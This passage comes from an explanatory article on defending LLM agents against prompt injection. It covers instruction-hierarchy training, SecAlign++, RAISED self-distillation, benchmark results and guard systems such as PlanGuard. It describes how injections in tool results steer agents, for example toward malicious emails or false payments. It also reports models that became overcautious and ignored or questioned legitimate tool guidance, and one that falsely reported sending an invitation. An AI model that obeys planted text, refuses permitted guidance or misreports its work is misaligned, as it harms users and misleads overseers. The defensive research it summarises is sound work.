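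Developers can train question-answering systems in a similar way. They combine a question whose answer they know with several unhelpful retrieved passages, and train the model to answer correctly anyway. Some examples should contain *only* unhelpful passages, and there the model should answer from memory or admit that it doesn't know. Without such examples, the model could learn that the answer is always somewhere in its context, which would strengthen a presumption of relevance. Nanochat, the small model that Gu and colleagues studied, needed this kind of practice, since a single unhelpful passage made it less accurate than it was with no passage at all.

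### Training on conflicts of authority

GSM-DC puts its distractors in the same message as the question, so they teach a model nothing about how to treat text from different sources. Instruction-hierarchy training teaches this directly. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5-Mini to prioritize instructions from the system first, then the developer, the user and finally tools.

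They define the right behaviour with sets. Let *A*₀ be all possible responses, and let *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on be the responses that satisfy each source's instructions, from the highest-ranked source down. Then

*A*ᵢ = *A*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *R*ᵢ if any response satisfies both, and *A*ᵢ = *A*ᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Each source of instructions narrows the set of acceptable responses, unless that would leave no response at all. If the system prompt forbids the model to reveal a PIN and the user asks for it, no response satisfies both, so the model ignores the user's request. But like OpenAI's summary of the hierarchy, the definition lets an agent obey the planted line about the itinerary, because that line doesn't conflict with any other instruction.

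The training has three steps:

1. A model drafts simple tasks, each with a high-ranking rule, such as never revealing a PIN, and a short program that checks whether a response obeys it.
2. An attacker model without safety guardrails writes a lower-ranking message meant to make the trained model break the rule. It tries the message on the current version of the model and revises it in light of the result.
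3. The trained model responds several times to the final message, the program scores the responses, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring ones more likely.

To keep models from scoring well by simply refusing whenever a password comes up, some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, and refusing them counts as failure. In one such task, the system prompt contains a password and a statement that it isn't confidential.

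Across 16 tests, the share of responses that respected the hierarchy rose from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent after training. The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the models and revise their attacks as they went. The attackers succeeded on 36.2 per cent of tasks with the original model and 11.7 per cent with the trained one, despite making more attempts per task against it. Scores in science and maths hardly changed, but the model's win rate in ordinary chat against an older model, o1, fell from 71 to 66 per cent, and a measure of users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

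The training carried over to agents, though unevenly. On OpenAI's internal injection test, which includes attempts to make agents send malicious emails, the model's score rose from 44 to 100 per cent. On a public test, CyberSecEval 2, it rose only from 88 to 91 per cent. The training tasks were about PINs and banned words, so the model must have learned something broader. The formula would permit many planted emails, so the model may also have learned something broader than the formula.

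### Preference training

*SecAlign* is a family of methods that train a model to prefer one response over another. Dhouib and colleagues describe a recent version, SecAlign++, which takes an ordinary request with accompanying data and inserts a second, unwanted instruction before or after the data. The original model answers the request alone to produce the preferred response, then answers the inserted instruction alone to produce the rejected one. The method also puts untrusted data under its own role label.

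The model then learns from these pairs by *direct preference optimisation*, or DPO. If *x* is the context with the injection, *y*₊ the preferred response and *y*₋ the rejected one, the quantity to minimise is

−log σ( β [ log (π(*y*₊|*x*) / π₀(*y*₊|*x*)) − log (π(*y*₋|*x*) / π₀(*y*₋|*x*)) ] ),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the original, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. Minimising this widens the gap between the two responses, compared with the original model. But only the gap matters, so training can make both responses less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. Nothing in the formula directly holds the model to its old behaviour when there is no injection.

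Dhouib and colleagues found that training a model what to disregard can damage its other abilities. When they doubled the training of Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 4.0 to 0.7 per cent. The model's score on a set of short programming problems also fell, from 64.6 to 13.4 per cent, which the security results alone would not have shown.

### Matching the model's own behaviour

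RAISED, the method that Dhouib and colleagues propose, instead trains a model to behave on an injected page as it would have behaved on the clean one. In the first stage, the original model creates its own training material:

1. It writes a small simulated world with working tools, a user's request and a test of whether the request has been fulfilled.
2. It tries to fulfil the request, and the researchers keep only the successful runs.
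3. It writes injections for some of the tool results, without seeing the user's request.

In the second stage, a copy of the model goes through the same runs, about half of them with the injections inserted. At each token *i* that the original model wrote, let *q*ᵢ be the probabilities it gave to possible next tokens in the clean run. The copy learns to minimise

Σ D_KL( *q*ᵢ ‖ *p*(· | *h*ᵢ) ),

where *h*ᵢ is everything before that token, with or without injections, and D_KL measures how far the copy's probabilities *p* are from *q*ᵢ. Researchers call this *self-distillation*, because the model is its own teacher.

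The table compares defences for Google's Gemma-4-12B on two tests, AgentDojo and the newer *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). Every AgentDyn task includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party.

| Defence | AgentDojo: task success, no attack | AgentDojo: task success, attacked | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDyn: task success, no attack | AgentDyn: task success, attacked | AgentDyn: attack success |
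|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 64.0% | 39.5% | 61.7% | 55.5% | 53.4% |
| PromptGuard 2 (filter) | 84.5% | 42.9% | 16.1% | 60.0% | 34.1% | 37.9% |
| SecAlign++ | 77.3% | 74.8% | 1.1% | 45.6% | 46.2% | 1.0% |
| RAISED | 83.5% | 80.5% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 55.5% | 1.6% |

RAISED stopped about as many attacks as SecAlign++ and kept almost all of the model's usefulness. Its scores on ten general tests stayed close to the original model's. The filter made attacks less likely to succeed, but it also made the attacked agent much less likely to finish its task, because the filter deletes the whole tool result when it finds an injection.

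Most of RAISED's advantage over SecAlign++ probably comes from its data. SecAlign++ was trained on single requests without tools. When the researchers used DPO on RAISED's training data, task success without attacks rose to 82.2 per cent on AgentDojo and 55.6 per cent on AgentDyn, within 1.3 and 4.4 points of RAISED. The AgentDyn gap is somewhat larger than the typical variation between training runs, so the training formula probably matters too, but training on realistic tool results may matter more.

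RAISED can't improve on its teacher, the original model. If that model would treat an anonymous comment about the conference as true, the trained copy will too, because the comment is part of the clean page. Except for a program that learns to break a particular model, the researchers tested only attacks written without reference to the defended model. In most cases that program had no successes to learn from, so they rightly don't count the result as evidence of robustness.

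### Ignoring too much

Tool results can contain legitimate instructions, but Dhouib and colleagues argue that earlier training taught models to distrust every instruction that appears there. Training against injections repeatedly penalises a model for doing what a tool result says. If it rarely rewards the model for following good advice in tool results, the easiest behaviour for it to learn is to use tool results as information and never act on their guidance.

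The researchers give seven harmless tasks in which Gemma had to act on such guidance. The original model and RAISED completed all seven, SecAlign++ completed three, and a version trained to copy fixed responses completed none. In one task, a tool told the agent to publish a syllabus before opening a course, and the SecAlign++ model asked the user whether it should. In another, it had to fetch an emailed code before inviting a collaborator, but it skipped the code and falsely reported that it had sent the invitation. This is worse than an unnecessary question because the user has no reason to step in. The researchers chose or wrote these tasks to illustrate the problem, so the results don't show how common it is.

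RAISED's training material addresses this problem. Many of its simulated tasks can be completed only by following a tool's guidance, and some of that guidance is worded like an injection, so the model can't rely on style alone. When the researchers removed the emphasis on these tasks, task success fell from 83.5 to 80.8 per cent on AgentDojo and from 60.0 to 56.7 per cent on AgentDyn. OpenAI's hierarchy training similarly included harmless requests that look forbidden. Without them, the model's average helpfulness score on safety tests fell from 77.3 to 61.3 per cent, while its score for respecting the hierarchy rose slightly, from 94.1 to 95.7 per cent.

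Security tests can fail to reveal that an agent disregards too much. According to Li and colleagues, who built AgentDyn, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require an agent to change its plan after reading something, and few of its pages contain helpful instructions. A defence that ignored every instruction in tool results would therefore do very well on AgentDojo. On AgentDyn, two filters that block suspicious tool results reduced task success to nearly zero.

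### Judgement or recognition

A model could do well after this training by judging each text's relevance and source, or just by recognising what attacks usually look like. Ye and colleagues, who developed the role probes, believe that today's models mostly recognise familiar attacks. They argue that developers who rely on this will have to anticipate every new attack in every wording. Relying on it also makes models suspicious of text they should trust. A model that can't tell its own reasoning from an imitation can protect itself only by trusting all reasoning less, and one that can't tell good guidance in a tool result from bad will have to trust tool results less.

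Li and colleagues' study of surface heuristics offers some support. They put two harmless exam questions in one prompt and gave them to older models trained with SecAlign or a related method, StruQ. Llama-3 with StruQ refused 6 per cent of the first questions and 90 per cent of the second. Mistral with SecAlign refused 1 per cent of the first and 90 per cent of the second. Without this training, neither model refused more than 4 per cent in either position on the same exam. Injections in the training data tended to come late in the prompt, so the models had apparently learned to reject whatever came second. SecAlign++ puts injections before or after the data at random to prevent this.

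Their evidence about trigger words is weaker than they suggest. They report that a single word common in attacks raises refusals by up to 50 per cent, but that figure compares two different sets of prompts and comes from a filter rather than a trained model. When they removed the trigger words from the same prompts, the filter's false alarms fell only from 58.5 to 47.7 per cent, so something else about the prompts caused most of them. The largest fall in false alarms for any filter was 30 points. Among the trained models, SecAlign's version of Mistral refused none of the prompts with trigger words.

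Newer results are more encouraging. SecAlign++ was trained on requests without tools and still cut the success rate of attacks on Gemma's tool use from 39.5 to 1.1 per cent, so it can't have memorised the situations in the test. Dhouib and colleagues compared hidden states on clean and injected versions of 88 contexts. In the early layers, injections changed the states of the RAISED model and the original in similar ways. The effect was greatest around layer 31, where it was about half as large in the RAISED model. The injection apparently still registers in the RAISED model but influences later processing less. The comparison doesn't show whether the model has recognised who is speaking, that the command is irrelevant or that the text looks like an attack.

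A better test would use injections that seem to belong to the task. The model that wrote RAISED's injections had no information about what the user wanted, so most of its commands probably had little to do with the request. A model could learn to resist them by judging whether a step is relevant to helping the user, but that wouldn't protect it against a false bill item or a buyer's false claim about a refund, which are relevant to the task. The training gives the model no practice in noticing when a relevant statement comes from somebody with a reason to lie. Asking models to consider an advertiser's motives helped a little in earlier experiments, so they have some ability to do this that training could build on.

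### Whether one kind of training helps with the other

Nobody seems to have tested whether a model trained to ignore distractors also resists injections, or the reverse. OpenAI's hierarchy training hints at some transfer, because it raised the model's score from 88 to 95 per cent on a set of tests labelled "distractors". But those tests are about conflicts between the system prompt and the user, not irrelevant facts in a problem.

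The three explanations of these failures predict different results from training. If a presumption of relevance causes both distraction and obedience to injections, training against either should reduce the other. If agents obey injections because they mistake who is speaking, training on GSM-DC shouldn't make them obey less, since its distractors and questions have the same source. If any text in the context shifts the output, the result should depend on the training method. RAISED penalises every change that inserted text makes to the model's next-token probabilities, including the small rise in a word's probability that Niu and colleagues measured, so it might reduce distraction too.

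Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model on distractors, one on injections, one on both and one on neither, then testing all four on both distractors and injections. They would need a larger model than Llama-3.2-1B, which is probably too weak to work as an agent. They should also include facts that matter to some users but not to others. RAISED's method could easily teach a model to behave as if the note about the pool weren't there, which would be a mistake when the user wants to swim.

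### Limiting what the text can affect

Developers can also design the system to limit the harm from untrusted text when the model misjudges it. *PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) assumes that, in normal operation, external content "should not influence the agent's decision-making logic". Dhouib and colleagues assume nearly the opposite, that following guidance from a tool is often part of the agent's task.

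PlanGuard uses a separate model, the planner, which sees only the user's request and the available tools, and lists the actions the request should need. The system allows an agent's action if it matches the list exactly and blocks any tool that isn't on the list. If the tool is listed but the details differ, another call to a model judges whether the difference is benign.

Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on InjecAgent with an agent they had told to obey commands in tool results. Attacks succeeded 72.8 per cent of the time without PlanGuard and never with it. PlanGuard wrongly blocked 1.49 per cent of harmless actions. Without its final judgement about details, it would have blocked 27 per cent in one part of the test and 38 per cent in the other.

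The planner never sees the page, so text on the page can't influence it. The model that judges the details lacks this guarantee, because it also reads the agent's stated reasoning, which an attacker's text may have influenced. InjecAgent is also an easy test of usefulness, because its tasks take a single step and never require a change of plan. In the hotel booking, a planner given only the request might list searching and booking but not reading the inbox. PlanGuard would then block the email to the stranger, but it would also stop the agent from fetching its confirmation code. If one action in 1,000 were an attack, only about 6 per cent of PlanGuard's blocks would be correct, even if it caught every attack.

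Other designs are meant to give the agent more freedom. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a checker that compares each proposed action with the user's request and a summary of what has happened so far, without seeing the raw external text. If the checker rejects an action, it returns a reason, and the agent can propose one alternative. Attack success fell to 0.65 per cent, and task completion fell by an average of 1.45 per cent. One weakness is that the system carries out the alternative without checking it.

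*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reruns an agent's last decision with the suspicious instructions removed from the untrusted text, without carrying anything out. If the proposed action changes, the system cleans the text and the agent continues. No attack succeeded in the AgentDojo tests, and false alarms ranged from 2.06 to 5.15 per cent. But a legitimate step, such as entering a confirmation code, also disappears when the system removes the instruction for it. Zhang and colleagues recognise that an action can depend on a page without the page's author misusing the agent, so the system still has to judge whether the user's request supports the action.

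The case for such limits is strongest when the possible harm is large and the task doesn't need the action. Training is meant to improve the agent's estimate of *p*, whereas a limit reduces *C*. If the agent can make only bookings that the user can cancel for free, the harm of wrongly rebooking the hotel might fall from 100 to 10, and the threshold from 50 to 9 per cent. The agent could then reasonably act on the comment about the conference, even with a poor idea of whether it was true.

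Limits reduce an agent's usefulness most when the user's request depends on what the text says. AgentDyn's tasks are all of this kind, and Li and colleagues report that defences built around an initial plan, including CaMeL, lost much of their usefulness there. A plan also doesn't protect the details that have to come from outside. A user who asks an agent to pay a bill has authorised a payment, but only the bill gives the amount. Russinovich's steering of hidden states had the same difficulty with a false item on a bill. The system can cap the payment, compare it with last month's or ask the user to approve it. A cap will sometimes block a genuine bill, and if most requests for approval are false alarms, the user may start approving them without looking.
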